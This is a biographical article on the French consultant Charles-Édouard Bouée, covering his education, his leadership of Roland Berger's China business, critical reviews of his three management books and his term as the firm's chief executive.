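# Charles-Édouard Bouée: consultant, chief executive of Roland Berger and investor

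## Education, early career and the years in China

Charles-Édouard Bouée (born 17 May 1969) is a French businessman who led Roland Berger, a management consultancy based in Munich, from June 2014 to June 2019. He was the first non-German to lead the firm. He had risen through its Paris office and then its business in China, and had published books on how to run companies, before his colleagues elected him chief executive. They re-elected him in 2018, and he resigned a year later. He now invests through the private equity firm Adagia Partners and two artificial intelligence ventures. Most of what is known about the first half of his career comes from biographies that his employer wrote, and the accounts differ in places.

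### A consultancy that its partners own

A strategy consultancy advises the leaders of companies and public bodies on questions such as whether to enter a market or buy a competitor, how to merge two organisations, and where to cut costs. It sends a team to the client for weeks or months and charges for the project. The senior consultants, called partners, win the clients and are responsible for the work. The best-known firms (McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Bain) are American, and Roland Berger has long presented itself as the European alternative.

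Roland Berger founded the firm that bears his name in 1967 with one secretary. According to the firm's *Partners elect Global Executive Committee and Supervisory Board* (2010), which includes a company history, revenue reached about €90 million in 1990 and €526 million in 2002. Deutsche Bank, a long-standing client, bought 75.1 percent of the firm in 1988, although Berger kept a majority of the votes. The plan depended on his friendship with the bank's head, Alfred Herrhausen, and collapsed when Herrhausen was murdered in 1989. The bank kept its shares as a silent partner, and the firm could not enter the United States because American law restricted what banks could own. In the mid-1990s Berger began passing shares to the partners. In 1998 they bought out the bank, and he reduced his voting rights to a single vote, the same as everyone else's.

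Since 2003 Roland Berger's partners have elected an executive committee, which runs the firm, and a separate supervisory board, which oversees the committee, as is usual in German companies. The chief executive proposes deputies and the supervisory board approves them, according to Roland Berger's *Charles-Edouard Bouée Elected New CEO* (2014). The partners also vote on whom to admit as new partners. In 2010 there were about 180 partners in a firm with 2,000 employees and revenue of €616 million the year before. Because the partners owned the firm and elected its leaders, a chief executive needed their support to win the job and to be re-elected.

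### Training and first jobs

Bouée holds a Master of Science from École Centrale Paris, an engineering school and one of the *grandes écoles*, the selective colleges that train many of French industry's managers. He also has a master's degree in law from Paris-Sud University and an MBA from Harvard Business School, which he finished in 1995.

He began work as an investment banker at Société Générale, on mergers and corporate finance. The biography that Roland Berger (2018) issued says he worked in London, while *Charles-Edouard BOUÉE*, a profile in the École Polytechnique alumni magazine La Jaune et la Rouge, says he worked in both Paris and London. From 1997 to 2001 he was a vice president in Paris at a firm that Roland Berger describes only as "an American strategy consultancy" and other biographical entries identify as A.T. Kearney. Some entries add an earlier spell as an associate at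 the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton. He could have held such a job in the two years between Harvard and 1997, but neither Roland Berger nor the alumni magazine mentions it, and the entries that do cite no source.

He joined Roland Berger in 2001, in his early thirties, as a senior partner. In Paris he headed two of its "competence centres", or industry groups, one for financial services and the other for energy and utilities. La Jaune et la Rouge reports that he also ran the firm's private equity work there, two decades before he entered that business himself.

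### Running China, then Asia

In 2006 Bouée became president and managing partner of the China business, with Shanghai as its main office. He appears as Chang Boyi in the Chinese text of the firm's joint press releases. In 2009 he took over the Asia Leadership Team, which covered Greater China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. In July 2010 he joined the global executive committee and took charge of France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Morocco. He was responsible for both these countries and Asia for the next three years.

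Roland Berger was already established in China when Bouée arrived. Roland Berger (2014), announcing an upgrade of the Shanghai office, dates its start there to 1983, while press releases from Bouée's own time put its entry into the Chinese market in 1984. How much the business grew under him is hard to establish. A note attached to the European Chamber's *Business Confidence Survey Begins* (2010) lists four offices, in Shanghai, Beijing, Hong Kong and Taipei, with more than 200 people in total. By 2014 there was a fifth, in Guangzhou, and the firm had over 600 employees across Asia. However, no headcount from 2006 is available for comparison, and the 2014 figure includes staff outside China, from Mumbai to Melbourne. The 2010 company history gives revenue only for the firm as a whole. In 2014 the founder credited Bouée with "developing markets around the globe", but this is weak evidence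 because he was welcoming him as the new chief executive.

In an interview for *Changed China challenges companies* (Chen, 2015), Bouée's firm reported that 70 percent of its clients in China were Chinese companies and that more than 95 percent of its staff there were local. Its work therefore went well beyond guiding Europeans into an unfamiliar market. The Shanghai office also trained staff for the other Asian offices, coordinated their marketing and lent them consultants. In September 2014, a few months after Bouée became chief executive, the municipal government recognised the office as the firm's Asia-Pacific headquarters. The firm described this as the first such recognition for a foreign consultancy in the city.

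### Surveys and studies with the European Chamber

Bouée's most public work in these years was a series of studies with the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (the European Chamber). Fifty-one companies founded it in 2000 to lobby the Chinese and European authorities, and by 2009 it had more than 1,400 members. Bouée sat on its Shanghai board. He was also a *conseiller du commerce extérieur*, one of the business people the French government appoints to advise it on foreign trade.

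The main joint product was the annual Business Confidence Survey. The Chamber sent a questionnaire to its members, analysts from both organisations wrote up the answers, and the Chamber took the results to Chinese ministries and to the European Commission. In a Chamber statement, Bouée said that for the 2008 edition his firm had added questions about companies' strategies and analysed the answers by company size, industry and time in China.

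The European Chamber's *Business Confidence Survey 2009* came out in the middle of the financial crisis. Bouée commented in it that the crisis had exposed an existing need for structural reform. More than 300 companies took part, and 98 percent of them had felt the crisis in their Chinese business. Even so, 37 percent said China had become more important to them, and only 3 percent said it had become less important. Just 13 percent thought the government's stimulus package was sufficient for the long-term health of the economy. More than half wanted freer competition and an end to existing monopolies.

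That November the two organisations published a sixty-page study of overcapacity in steel, aluminium, cement, plastics, refining and wind-power equipment. Bouée told the Associated Press that Chinese steel mills could produce 660 million tons a year but had sold less than 500 million the year before (McDonald, 2009, *China Stimulus Could Fuel Trade Conflicts Says EU Report*). The mills were still adding another 58 million tons of capacity.

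According to the European Chamber's (2009) summary, the study argued that surplus plant reduces profit margins, leaving companies with less to spend on research. Loans that financed the idle capacity go bad, and the waste harms the environment. When demand abroad also falls, trading partners respond with anti-dumping cases, which are complaints that exporters are selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices. Bouée said the immediate causes were that exports to the United States and Europe had plummeted just as investment in some sectors rose sharply. The proposed remedies included more household consumption, more competition in services, market-driven mergers, and prices for capital and energy that reflected their cost. The study also recommended giving central agencies more power over local governments that shielded their own producers.

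The Chamber counted 125 news reports on the study in six weeks and announced the result under the headline *Chamber’s Overcapacity Study Hits A New Record in Media Coverage* (2010). The study's effect on policy looks slight. When the European Chamber (2016) returned to the subject, this time covering eight industries, it called the central government's efforts since the first study ineffectual.

Nearly 600 European companies answered the 2011 survey, and 71 percent reported higher profits than a year earlier, up from 43 percent in the previous edition. "It's the first time that there is so much profitability," Bouée said in *Confidence with a caveat* (Moody, Hodges and Hu, 2011), an article in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily. But the share of companies that thought the authorities favoured domestic firms had also risen, from 33 to 43 percent, and 46 percent expected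 the playing field to become even more uneven.

Bouée mostly left that complaint to others. In the European Chamber's *European Business in China Performing Well in a Competitive Environment* (2011), the Chamber's president, Davide Cucino, asked for equal treatment and open markets, while Bouée talked about Chinese competitors. He said they had improved their brands, selling and product quality, and that European companies would have to understand local customers better and set their own goods apart. The Chamber and Bouée divided the subjects in much the same way in the 2009 release. Roland Berger had many Chinese clients and so had an obvious reason to avoid quarrelling with the Chinese government, but Bouée may simply have kept to what he knew best.

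The surveys are limited evidence about doing business in China. They polled Chamber members, so they missed companies that had failed there and left. Roland Berger also had a commercial interest, because a report on the difficulties of the Chinese market is a good advertisement for a firm that advises companies on it. Neither point makes the figures wrong, and the repeated complaints about regulation suggest that the reports did not omit bad news.

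The European Chamber's *Asia-Pacific Regional Headquarters Study* (2011), a smaller joint project, compared 15 cities as possible Asian headquarters for large foreign companies. Singapore and Hong Kong scored well on law, tax and politics. Shanghai joined them in the top three mainly because it was close to the market. Roland Berger later chose Shanghai for its own regional headquarters.

### What he told foreign companies

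*Understanding the difference* (Wang, 2013), again in China Daily, is a long interview with Bouée from early 2013, when he had led the China business for about six years. It repeats some ideas from his first book on Chinese management, but much of it is practical advice. He argued that foreign companies needed to put more Chinese elements into their management without giving up their own culture. His example was KFC, which arrived with its American business model, found that Chinese customers ate chicken differently, and adapted.

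He viewed *guanxi*, the personal connections through which much Chinese business is done, more favourably than many foreigners did. He thought it could become "competent guanxi", a form of mutual trust between capable people. He also told foreign firms that they would make progress only if they understood the government's role, and he approved of its intervention to stop a price war between the online retailers 360buy (now JD.com), Suning and Gome. These views were friendlier to the state than those in the Chamber's surveys, though some of the difference may come from the newspaper's choice of what to print.

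However, he also said that Chinese banks had long enjoyed a protected market and needed to become more efficient, and that state-owned companies had capital and official support but still had to learn to compete abroad. He thought the 2009 stimulus had been right because the system was close to collapse, but he opposed another large one because an economy that was only slow did not need "strong medicine". He saw slow growth as a chance for strong companies to buy weak ones, as the overcapacity study had also recommended.

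### The Magnolia award and the residence permit

In 2012 the Shanghai government gave Bouée its Magnolia Gold Award for services to the city's development and to relations between China and Europe. The city's highest honour for foreigners is the title of Honorary Citizen, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai honors 30 expatriates for their contributions to the city* (2025), so Roland Berger's 2018 biography slightly overstates the award in calling it "the highest accolade available to foreigners in Shanghai".

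The gold award is still hard to get. Shanghai Daily's *Foreigners earn city's top awards*, an undated article about the award's twentieth year, 2012, reports that fourteen foreigners received honours at the ceremony, two of them as Honorary Citizens. The city had by then given 259 gold awards since 1993. Candidates normally need to have won the Magnolia Silver Award first, according to Shanghai Daily's *Magnolia awards for city expats*, which apparently dates from 2011. That article also calls the gold award the city's top honour for expatriates, so the firm was repeating a common description.

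By August 2015, Bouée had also obtained a Chinese "green card", a permanent residence permit for foreigners. According to Roland Berger, China issued only a few hundred a year. He was then running the firm from offices in Shanghai, Munich and Paris.

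## The management books

Besides his writing on artificial intelligence, Bouée published three management books while at Roland Berger. In the first (2010), he described how Chinese entrepreneurs manage. In the second (2013), he urged Western companies to adopt a similar style and to use President Obama's military doctrine as another model. The third (2018), which he edited with his colleague Stefan Schaible, collects cases, many of them from the firm's client work. Roland Berger sold advice on the subject of each book, so it stood to gain if the ideas convinced readers.

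### *China's Management Revolution*

Palgrave Macmillan published Bouée's *China's Management Revolution* in November 2010 with a 2011 copyright date. Roland Berger holds the copyright, and a library entry lists the book in the series "Think: act", which is also the name of the firm's magazine.

Bouée divides recent Chinese business history at 2008. For thirty years before that, he argues, the country ran an "American experiment". Deng Xiaoping began opening the economy in 1978, and Chinese managers who had studied abroad brought home Harvard Business School methods. Bouée thinks the government saw the limits of this approach before the financial crisis did any damage. In *Key business trinity*, an interview for China Daily's European weekly (Hodges, 2011), he said officials were already cutting loans to the south in April 2007 to squeeze out rule-breaking entrepreneurs, such as exporters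 of unsafe toys. In his view, Chinese companies were now developing their own model.

The subtitle, *Spirit, Land, Energy*, names the model's three supports. Spirit is the entrepreneurs, land is the government and energy is the people. Bouée told Hodges that China was the only country where all three were strong. He did not say how to measure this, and he admitted that the model was hard to describe because it was so young.

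Bouée lists nine traits of Chinese management. *China's new management style*, a favourable review on the Inflection Point blog, explains each of them. Three (dynamic, adapted and flexible) concern change. A Chinese manager has a broad vision and good tactics but no detailed strategy between the two, waits for the right moment, and can change direction without losing face because there was no fixed plan to abandon. "Synthetic" means taking whatever works from any source. "Mutual" refers to the obligations between a company and its staff, and "consensual" to a boss who decides like an emperor, but only after long discussion with advisers. Bouée attributes a preference for Microsoft Word over PowerPoint to this consensual style, since documents invite more discussion than slides, which present a conclusion. The remaining traits are spiritual (drawing on Confucian and Daoist thought), disciplined,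 and natural, meaning that the style grew out of Chinese conditions.

Bouée also divides management into three levels: "knowing" the facts and theories, "doing" the work skilfully, and "being", which covers values and beliefs. He told Wang that Western business schools had focused on the first two and were finding the third very difficult to teach.

He interviewed ten leading Chinese chief executives for evidence. Zhang Ruimin of the appliance maker Haier told him that the most interesting challenge was explaining the company's business model to foreign managers. Zhang Yong, who runs the hotpot restaurant chain Haidilao, rented his premises even when buying would have been more profitable, so that he could spend more on his staff.

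Such interviews are a good way to learn how successful founders see their own companies, but they cannot show that the nine traits caused the success. Other companies may have had the same traits and failed, and almost any management style looks good in an economy growing by ten percent a year. Bouée expected the style to change. He told Wang that the founders of the 1980s and 1990s were retiring and that their better-trained children would bring in "more professional management".

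Haidilao is also a weaker example of a distinctly Chinese management style than Bouée's account suggests. Christensen, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, reports that the company professes Confucian values and treats its staff generously, but has replaced the usual Chinese chain of command with a flatter, more Western structure in which restaurant managers make many decisions without head office. Only 10 percent of frontline staff leave each year, against a national average of 20.8 percent. Bouée could answer that borrowing is part of the Chinese model, since "synthetic" is one of his nine traits. But if both native and borrowed practices count as Chinese management, it is hard to think of a finding that would contradict him.

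The business professors Useem, Singh and colleagues, who had unusual access to the founders and leaders of large private companies in China, also treat Alibaba, Lenovo and Haier as a different kind of company from their American and Japanese predecessors. Bouée predicted in 2011 that companies elsewhere would start copying the Chinese model within twenty years. He advised foreign companies to ask whether China needed them and to invest in health and well-being, which he saw as the aims of the government's new five-year plan.

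The publisher's page carries praise from the chairman of Tsingtao Brewery, an editor at the Financial Times and professors at INSEAD and Tsinghua University, but publishers choose such endorsements to sell books. A review of *China's Management Revolution* by getAbstract, a company that summarises business books, is more independent. The reviewer scored it 7 and praised Bouée's "outstanding job" of explaining the Chinese system, but found parts of the book dry and repetitive.

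The harshest review came from a blogger who signed as THS and complained that *China's Management Revolution* (2011) never properly explains how a free market can coexist with party rule. THS also doubted that present-day Chinese practice descends from Western theorists such as Frederick Taylor and Ronald Coase, a link to which Bouée gives only a few paragraphs. The first complaint is serious, because Bouée told Hodges that government, entrepreneurs and people were all "working in the same interests", which leaves little room for conflict between a company and the state. THS is less convincing in accusing Bouée of presenting China as almost unharmed by the financial crisis, since getAbstract summarises the book as saying that the crisis "rocked China". Bouée does not appear to have replied.

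### *Light Footprint Management*

In *Light Footprint Management* (Bloomsbury, 2013), Bouée turned from describing Chinese companies to advising Western ones. He starts from VUCA (volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous), an acronym the US Army War College used to describe the world its future generals would face. In *VUCA, Dao and learning from China*, an article from the same summer, he claimed that these conditions were upsetting Western strategies but not Chinese entrepreneurs, who had grown up with them. In his account, Chinese managers expect success to turn into failure and failure into success, so they pursue several opportunities at once. Confucian *li*, the rules of proper conduct, keeps order inside the company while everything outside it changes. He conceded that the style was "not a perfect adaptation".

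The military model comes from Obama's preference for drones, cyber-attacks and special forces over large ground armies. Bouée explained its appeal in an essay for his French blog, and the firm republished the essay in English as *A new approach to corporate strategy* (2016). His examples are the commando raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a computer virus aimed at Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and 265 CIA drone strikes between January 2009 and April 2012. In each case the United States could hit an enemy while exposing few of its own people. It was also cheaper. He puts the price of an armed Reaper drone at $53 million and that of a new F-35 fighter at about $130 million. He then turned the doctrine into seven rules.

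| Military element | Rule for a company |
|---|---|
| Cyber-warfare | Use data and predictive models, and protect your own systems |
| Drones | Invest in modular units that keep the company lean and able to change course |
| Special forces | Rely on small, committed teams with several kinds of expertise |
| A president in the war room, commandos free to act | Combine a strong central command with teams that make their own decisions |
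| Local allies | Outsource, and work with partners on the spot |
| Secrecy | Hide your intentions so that you can surprise competitors |
| Civilians killed by mistake | Accept responsibility for collateral damage and limit it, rather than trying to prevent it |

Roland Berger's *LFP* (2013), the firm's summary of the book, describes Western companies as "obliged" to follow. *Light Footprint Management*, the web page where the firm markets the idea, explains why most clearly. It argues that technology and consumer habits now change so quickly that a strategy is obsolete before managers finish writing it, and that working with outside partners has become so cheap that it often pays better than building the same skills in-house. A company with a large headquarters and high fixed costs is therefore at a disadvantage against leaner rivals.

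This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The firm states that around 75 percent of the world's biggest bankruptcies happened between 2009 and 2015, and takes this as proof that older management methods have stopped working. It does not say which bankruptcies it counted. The period also begins during a financial crisis, which could explain many of the failures.

Bouée's essay does not name a company that did better by following the seven rules. *Game changer in today's VUCA world*, an article he wrote with the firm's founder, Roland Berger, does not name one either. It lists five sources of uncertainty, from war to epidemics, and recommends light footprint management as the answer, but gives no results.

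The most concrete application is accelerated zero-based budgeting, a service that Roland Berger sells. In ordinary zero-based budgeting, managers justify every expense from scratch instead of adjusting last year's figures, which takes up a lot of their time. The firm's version usually takes twelve weeks. In the first four, the client's staff and the consultants establish what each unit is for, what it does and what it costs. In the next four, they look for improvements and decide what level of service each unit should provide. In the last four, they write the savings into budgets and organisation charts. The firm compares the process to a drone because it is cheap and precisely targeted. The process is a faster form of an existing cost-cutting exercise and does not depend on military doctrine, though a client may well find it useful.

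### How far the military comparison holds

According to Roland Berger, the lesson of the Obama doctrine is that the more lightly you tread, the fewer unintended consequences you cause. One of Bouée's own examples counts against this. He notes in the essay that the virus meant for Iran escaped its creators' control and spread to other countries in 2010.

The drone record is also worse than he assumed. In These Times' *Death from Above, Remotely Controlled* reports that after a strike accidentally killed two Western aid workers, the administration admitted it had not known whom it was targeting. The article also cites a calculation that fewer than 4 percent of the nearly 4,000 people killed by drones in Pakistan belonged to al-Qaeda. A New Statesman reviewer of books on drone warfare (2015) argued that a precise weapon is of little use to operators who cannot tell who the target is. Fast, cheap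 cuts are likewise of little use to a company that does not understand the unit it is cutting. Much of this criticism came after Bouée's book, but he already knew that drones had hit civilians by mistake and based a rule on this.

That rule transfers badly to business. A company has to keep dealing with the employees, suppliers and customers it harms, and many of them can sue or leave. Bouée mentions "many types of collateral damage" in companies but does not describe any.

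Bouée's use of the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, whom he credits with anticipating special forces, raises a further difficulty. By Bouée's own account, Sun Tzu recommended using regular and special forces at the same time, so a company that kept only the light units would be following half of the doctrine. The United States could send a few commandos into Pakistan partly because it had the world's most powerful regular military behind them.

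Bouée's better argument is that the American military and Chinese private business, though very different, developed similar habits under similar pressure. But he selected both examples, and they are less alike than he suggests. He describes hierarchy as essential to Chinese management, while Roland Berger recommends flat hierarchies and warns that top-down projects range from "fruitless to disastrous". The seven rules may still be good advice. Small expert teams and low fixed costs suit many companies, but the evidence for them has to come from companies that have tried them.

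Bouée presented the idea in a six-minute Harvard Business Review video, *Leading with a Light Footprint* (2014), and in an interview for the journal Strategic Direction, *Leading in uncertain times* (2014). The book does not seem to have had any independent reviews, and the notices that exist mostly repeat the publisher's description. The nearest thing to a rebuttal is *Is VUCA the end of strategy and leadership?*, an article Mancesti wrote for the Swiss business school IMD, which does not mention Bouée. Bouée's firm promised "post-strategic" organisations, whereas Mancesti argued that companies in a volatile world need strategy more than ever.

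### *Re-entrepreneuring*

The third book, *Re-entrepreneuring*, grew out of plans for Roland Berger's fiftieth anniversary. The partners asked what had stayed the same since 1967 and decided that they had always helped clients recover the energy of their early years. Bouée and Schaible (2019) thank Tom Lloyd for helping them sift about fifty case studies and put the ideas into words. Bloomsbury published the book in October 2018, and the title page credits "Roland Berger Partners" and lists the two men as co-editors.

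They argue that successful companies gradually stop looking for opportunities and start protecting what they have. When the market changes, such a company should return to its original purpose, look at what it now owns and knows, and put those assets to a new use. They call this thinking "with the box" rather than outside it. They are sceptical of the usual ways large companies imitate start-ups. Employees in an internal incubator often lack real autonomy, and a stake in an outside start-up makes no use of the company's own strengths.

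The German travel group TUI is their first example. In the 1960s the tour operator Tigges saw that tourism's future lay in air travel. Operators had to book charter seats in advance, which tied up a lot of cash, and Tigges was too small to do this on the scale the market demanded. In 1968 it joined three other companies to form TUI. The new group centralised accounting, tax, purchasing and market research, but each brand's managers still designed their own tours. Customer numbers passed one million the following year. Roland Berger's *How mature companies can reignite their start-up spirit* (2018) describes the same division of work at Wargaming, a Belarusian video game maker that centralised its support functions and left creative work to local studios. This division of work also resembles the fourth light footprint rule, which combines central command with independent teams.

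The TUI merger was sensible, but it is harder to see as a return to start-up habits, because the four companies solved their problem by becoming bigger and sharing a head office.

When Steve Jobs returned to Apple in 1997, he cut the product line by 70 percent and dismissed about 3,000 of 11,000 employees. Apple then built the iPod and its music business partly from things it already had, such as FireWire, a connection for moving files between devices. This fits Bouée and Schaible's advice about existing assets very well. But they also claim to have separated entrepreneurial energy from the entrepreneur, so that any established organisation can use it, and Apple is a poor example of that because it recovered under its founder.

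Bouée's magazine essay *To be entrepreneurial takes an evolutionary ethos* (2019) gives an example without a returning founder. The Dutch Kidney Foundation raised money and informed patients, but its director, Tom Oostrom, wanted a portable dialysis machine. Existing manufacturers had little reason to develop one that would undercut their own business. The foundation returned to its original mission of improving patients' lives, broke the machine down into components, found experts on each, and set up a for-profit company, Neokidney, to develop it. Bouée writes that the foundation had solved a problem deadlocked for 70 years, but he reports no patients using the device, so his example shows only a promising way to organise the work.

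Bouée and Schaible also cite a study of 29,688 companies that listed on the stock market between 1960 and 2009. Those that listed before 1970 had a 92 percent chance of lasting another five years, compared with 63 percent for those that listed between 2000 and 2009. Newly listed companies therefore seem to have become more fragile, but the book is mainly for old companies, and the study did not test the book's proposed remedy.

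The editors reinterpreted the firm's past projects and admit that the partners "didn't always recognize" entrepreneurial energy at the time, so they fitted the theory to projects whose results they already knew. The label is also very broad, with chapters on Ford of Europe, German labour market reform, the privatisation of East German industry and, under the heading "A painless death", the winding down of the coal company Ruhrkohle. According to the preface, the firm had already had "some success in the market" with a service called entrepreneurial restructuring.

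Chris Furnell, a consultant on organisational change, reviewed *Re-entrepreneuring* warmly for theHRDIRECTOR, a magazine for personnel managers. He singled out the chapter on the German labour reforms as proof that even government institutions can innovate, and liked the idea that the amount of entrepreneurial activity in an organisation matters more than the number of recognisable entrepreneurs. No critical review seems to have appeared.

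## Chief executive of Roland Berger, 2014–2019

The partners of Roland Berger turned down two takeovers in the four years before they elected Bouée. The Big Four accounting groups (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) were buying strategy consultancies in this period. Deloitte bought Monitor, PwC bought Booz & Company and EY bought The Parthenon Group, according to Consultancy.eu's *Charles-Edouard Bouée steps down as CEO of Roland Berger* (2019). Roland Berger was much smaller than the leading American firms and had financial difficulties, so a large buyer could have helped it, but the partners would have given up their independence.

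### The Deloitte merger and the talks with EY

In November 2010 the firm came close to merging with Deloitte's strategy business. According to City A.M.'s *Deloitte fails to convince Roland Berger to merge*, the two sides had apparently already agreed on a chief executive and were studying the regulatory hurdles. Deloitte would have gained a strategy arm with annual revenue of nearly $3 billion, more than three times Roland Berger's own, according to Consulting Magazine's *Roland Berger to Deloitte thanks but no thanks* (2010).

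The partners met on Saturday 20 November and rejected the merger. Two days later Martin Wittig, the chief executive, and Burkhard Schwenker, the chairman of the supervisory board, explained the decision in an email to former employees, which the French trade website Consultor reprinted in *Roland Berger reste independant*. Wittig and Schwenker wrote that the merger could have made the firm the world's second-largest strategy consultancy from the start, but that nearly all the partners had preferred independence. The partners saw the advantages of size but did not want to risk the firm's values and entrepreneurial spirit.

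The email also announced that the partners, including the founder, would fund their choice by increasing their financial commitments. City A.M. put the sum at around £43 million. Bouée had joined the executive committee that July, but how he argued in the debate is not known. Later accounts differ on who rescued the firm. *Stefan Schaible & Tijo Collot d'Escury Deputy CEOs of Roland Berger* (2014), an article on the trade website Consultancy.uk, credits a last-minute injection of capital by the founder. In 2019 Consultancy.eu also credited Deutsche Bank, which is odd because the partners had bought the bank out years earlier. The bank may have acted as a lender, but the article does not give the terms.

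Wittig resigned on 4 May 2013 because he needed urgent medical treatment. Roland Berger's *Change at the Top* (2013) announced that Schwenker, who had run the firm from 2003 to 2010, would return as chief executive. At the same meeting the partners told management to examine "external options", which reopened the question of a sale.

Several of the Big Four were interested in Roland Berger. Consultancy.eu's *Charles-Edouard Bouée and Stefan Schaible re-elected Roland Berger's leaders* (2018) names Deloitte, EY and PwC, while a 2019 article on the same website lists KPMG instead of EY. The 2018 version is probably right, because *Roland Berger Strategy Consultants remains independent* (2013), published the day after the partners decided, describes a merger with EY as the only serious alternative to independence. About 250 partners flew in for the vote on 18 December 2013, and a large majority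 chose to stay independent. According to the 2013 article, such mergers are difficult because Big Four firms and strategy consultancies have different cultures, assignments and pay scales. A.T. Kearney's earlier merger with the technology company EDS had ended in what the article calls a disaster.

Bouée was chief operating officer during most of these talks. Roland Berger's announcement of his election as chief executive dates his appointment as chief operating officer to May 2013, but the firm's 2018 biography gives July. July is more likely, since the announcement of Wittig's resignation in May still calls Bouée the head of Asia and does not mention a new job. Biographies that start his term as chief executive in 2013 have probably confused the two posts.

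As chief operating officer, Bouée was responsible for the firm's global operations. Schwenker said that Bouée had played "a key role in the realignment of the partnership" in those twelve months. By September 2014, the firm had already changed its office network, the profitability of its offices and its internal efficiency. Part of the programme that later accounts attribute to Bouée therefore began under Schwenker, when Bouée was in practice his deputy.

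### The election of June 2014

The partners elected Bouée, then 45, at their regular meeting in Frankfurt on 28 June 2014. Two hundred partners took part. The firm did not publish the number of votes or say whether anyone stood against him. Schwenker moved back to the supervisory board.

Bouée then proposed his team, and the supervisory board approved it about two months later. Stefan Schaible became deputy chief executive for Germany and the rest of Central Europe, and also ran the German business. Tijo Collot d'Escury, who had built the Dutch office from nothing, became the second deputy, responsible for the Netherlands, Northern Europe, Britain and the United States. Four others completed the executive committee. Bouée kept direct responsibility for Asia.

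### Partners who left and staff who joined

In October 2014 he presented a growth strategy that aimed to triple the firm's size, according to a Consultancy.eu headline that month. *Roland Berger hits major milestone*, a 2017 article for the firm's fiftieth anniversary, repeats the target. Consultancy.eu reported that the strategy called for more staff, a wider range of services and a smaller network of countries. The strategy depended on partners who wanted the firm to remain independent, because those hoping for a sale had little reason to put money and years into a long rebuilding.

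Consultancy.eu reports that several partners who did not share this aim "were dropped or bought out", but gives no names or numbers. The firm still counted about 250 partners in June 2014. In November, *13 new partners in 10 countries for Roland Berger* (2014) reported that thirteen promotions had raised the total to 220, which implies that around forty partners had left. However, the firm had used the figure of 250 since May 2013, so some of them may have left before Bouée took over, and others may have retired or found better jobs.

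Over the same five months, the published number of employees fell from 2,700 to 2,400. The firm planned to grow from there to the size of A.T. Kearney, Oliver Wyman and Strategy& (formerly Booz & Company). It promoted its own consultants and hired partners from competitors, including Boston Consulting Group and Deloitte, as *BCG & Deloitte advisors join Roland Berger as partner* describes. Bouée said in July 2016 that since January the firm had appointed 23 partners, four of them returning employees, and hired about 350 consultants (Roland Berger, 2016).

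This hiring barely changed the size of the firm. Lünendonk & Hossenfelder, a German market research company, ranks consultancies every year using information from the companies and its own estimates. The table combines its *Lünendonk-Liste 2017* (2017) and *Lünendonk-Liste 2018* (2018).

| Firm | Employees, 2015 | Employees, 2017 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger | 2,300 | 2,400 | 4% |
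| A.T. Kearney | 3,456 | 4,000 | 16% |
| Oliver Wyman | 4,000 | 4,700 | 18% |
| Bain & Company | 6,400 | 8,000 | 25% |
| Boston Consulting Group | 12,000 | 16,000 | 33% |

Consultants change jobs often, so a firm has to hire many people just to stay the same size. Roland Berger's *Paris Alumni Newsletter* (2017) reports that former employees of the Paris office had stayed 3.69 years on average. At that rate, the whole firm would have to replace about 650 of its 2,400 people each year. This estimate is probably too high, because the average leaves out partners and others who never left, but turnover helps explain why 350 recruits in six months made so little difference. For 2018 the firm planned to hire 500 to 600 consultants worldwide. According to Consultancy.eu's *Roland Berger plans to add 200 consultants in Germany this year* (2018), about three quarters of the German recruits were expected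 to add to the headcount rather than replace people who left, yet in June 2019 the firm still gave its headcount as 2,400.

### The cut in countries

Roland Berger had spread a small workforce over many countries. According to Consultancy.eu, it had offices in more than 40 countries in 2012, and Bouée withdrew from those that brought in little in fees or profit, leaving 34. Regional hubs and digital technology were supposed to let consultants serve clients in the countries the firm had left.

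The starting figure looks wrong. Roland Berger's *Communication on Progress for the UN Global Compact* (2013), which covers the year from July 2012, lists 51 offices in 36 countries, and the firm published the same figures when it elected Bouée. A cut from 36 countries to 34 is small, and by December 2018 the number was back to 35. These totals show only the net change, so he may have closed more offices than this and opened others elsewhere. But the firm remained thinly spread, with 75 employees per country in 2014 and about 71 in June 2018, compared with more than 200 at Bain.

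### Terra Numerata

Clients increasingly wanted help with data and software, which a traditional strategy consultancy could not provide alone. In the two years before May 2017, many consultancies responded by buying creative and design agencies, according to Lünendonk & Hossenfelder. Roland Berger had instead set up a network in 2014, Terra Numerata, made up of start-ups, technology suppliers, incubators and investors. The firm could bring in a network member when a digital project needed skills it lacked. This cost less than buying companies and followed Bouée's light footprint rule about working with outside partners. The firm also dropped "Strategy Consultants" from its name.

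Membership grew from more than 50 companies in January 2017 to more than 100 in June 2018. The best-known joint project was Spielfeld, a centre for digital innovation that the firm ran in Berlin with the payments company Visa. The membership figures are poor evidence of commercial success, because joining a network costs little and the firm did not publish how many projects or how much revenue the network produced. A network also has the disadvantage that its members, unlike acquired companies, can work for competitors.

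### Knowledge, Technology, Capital

In the Paris newsletter, Bouée explained a wider plan that he called KTC, for "Knowledge, Technology, Capital". Knowledge was strategy consulting, the firm's main business. Technology meant collaborating with outside companies, with Terra Numerata as the model. Capital meant supporting the business of investing, and the firm entered two such ventures in France in 2016.

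Roland Berger set up a fund, Augesco Ventures, with the newspaper group Les Echos–Le Parisien. Bouée described it as "services for equity", an arrangement in which a young company pays for services with shares. Start-ups are short of cash, so this gives them help they could not otherwise afford. The investor risks its staff's time (or, in a newspaper's case, perhaps its advertising space) and earns something only if the shares become valuable. Bouée did not specify which services each partner would provide.

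In September 2016 Roland Berger formed B & Capital, a private equity venture for small and medium-sized French companies, with four investment professionals, led by Philippe Zurawski and Bertrand Tissot, who had worked together for more than ten years. They planned to concentrate on business services, health, retail, technology, specialised industry and the environment. Roland Berger was to help them find companies to buy, monitor and improve those companies, and sell them. This would give the investors a consultancy's industry knowledge and international contacts, which a small fund could hardly build for itself.

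In January 2017 B & Capital had not yet applied for the licence it needed from the French financial regulator to raise a first fund. The newsletter therefore describes only a plan for B & Capital, and it reports no investments or returns for Augesco Ventures. Bouée did not discuss a possible conflict of interest. Roland Berger advised private equity firms, and some of them might have objected to it helping another fund bid for the same companies.

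### Revenue and profit

In December 2018, Roland Berger announced a record year, with expected revenue of about €600 million, some 13 percent more than in 2017 (Roland Berger, 2018). According to a later speaker biography, Bouée doubled revenue and quadrupled profit.

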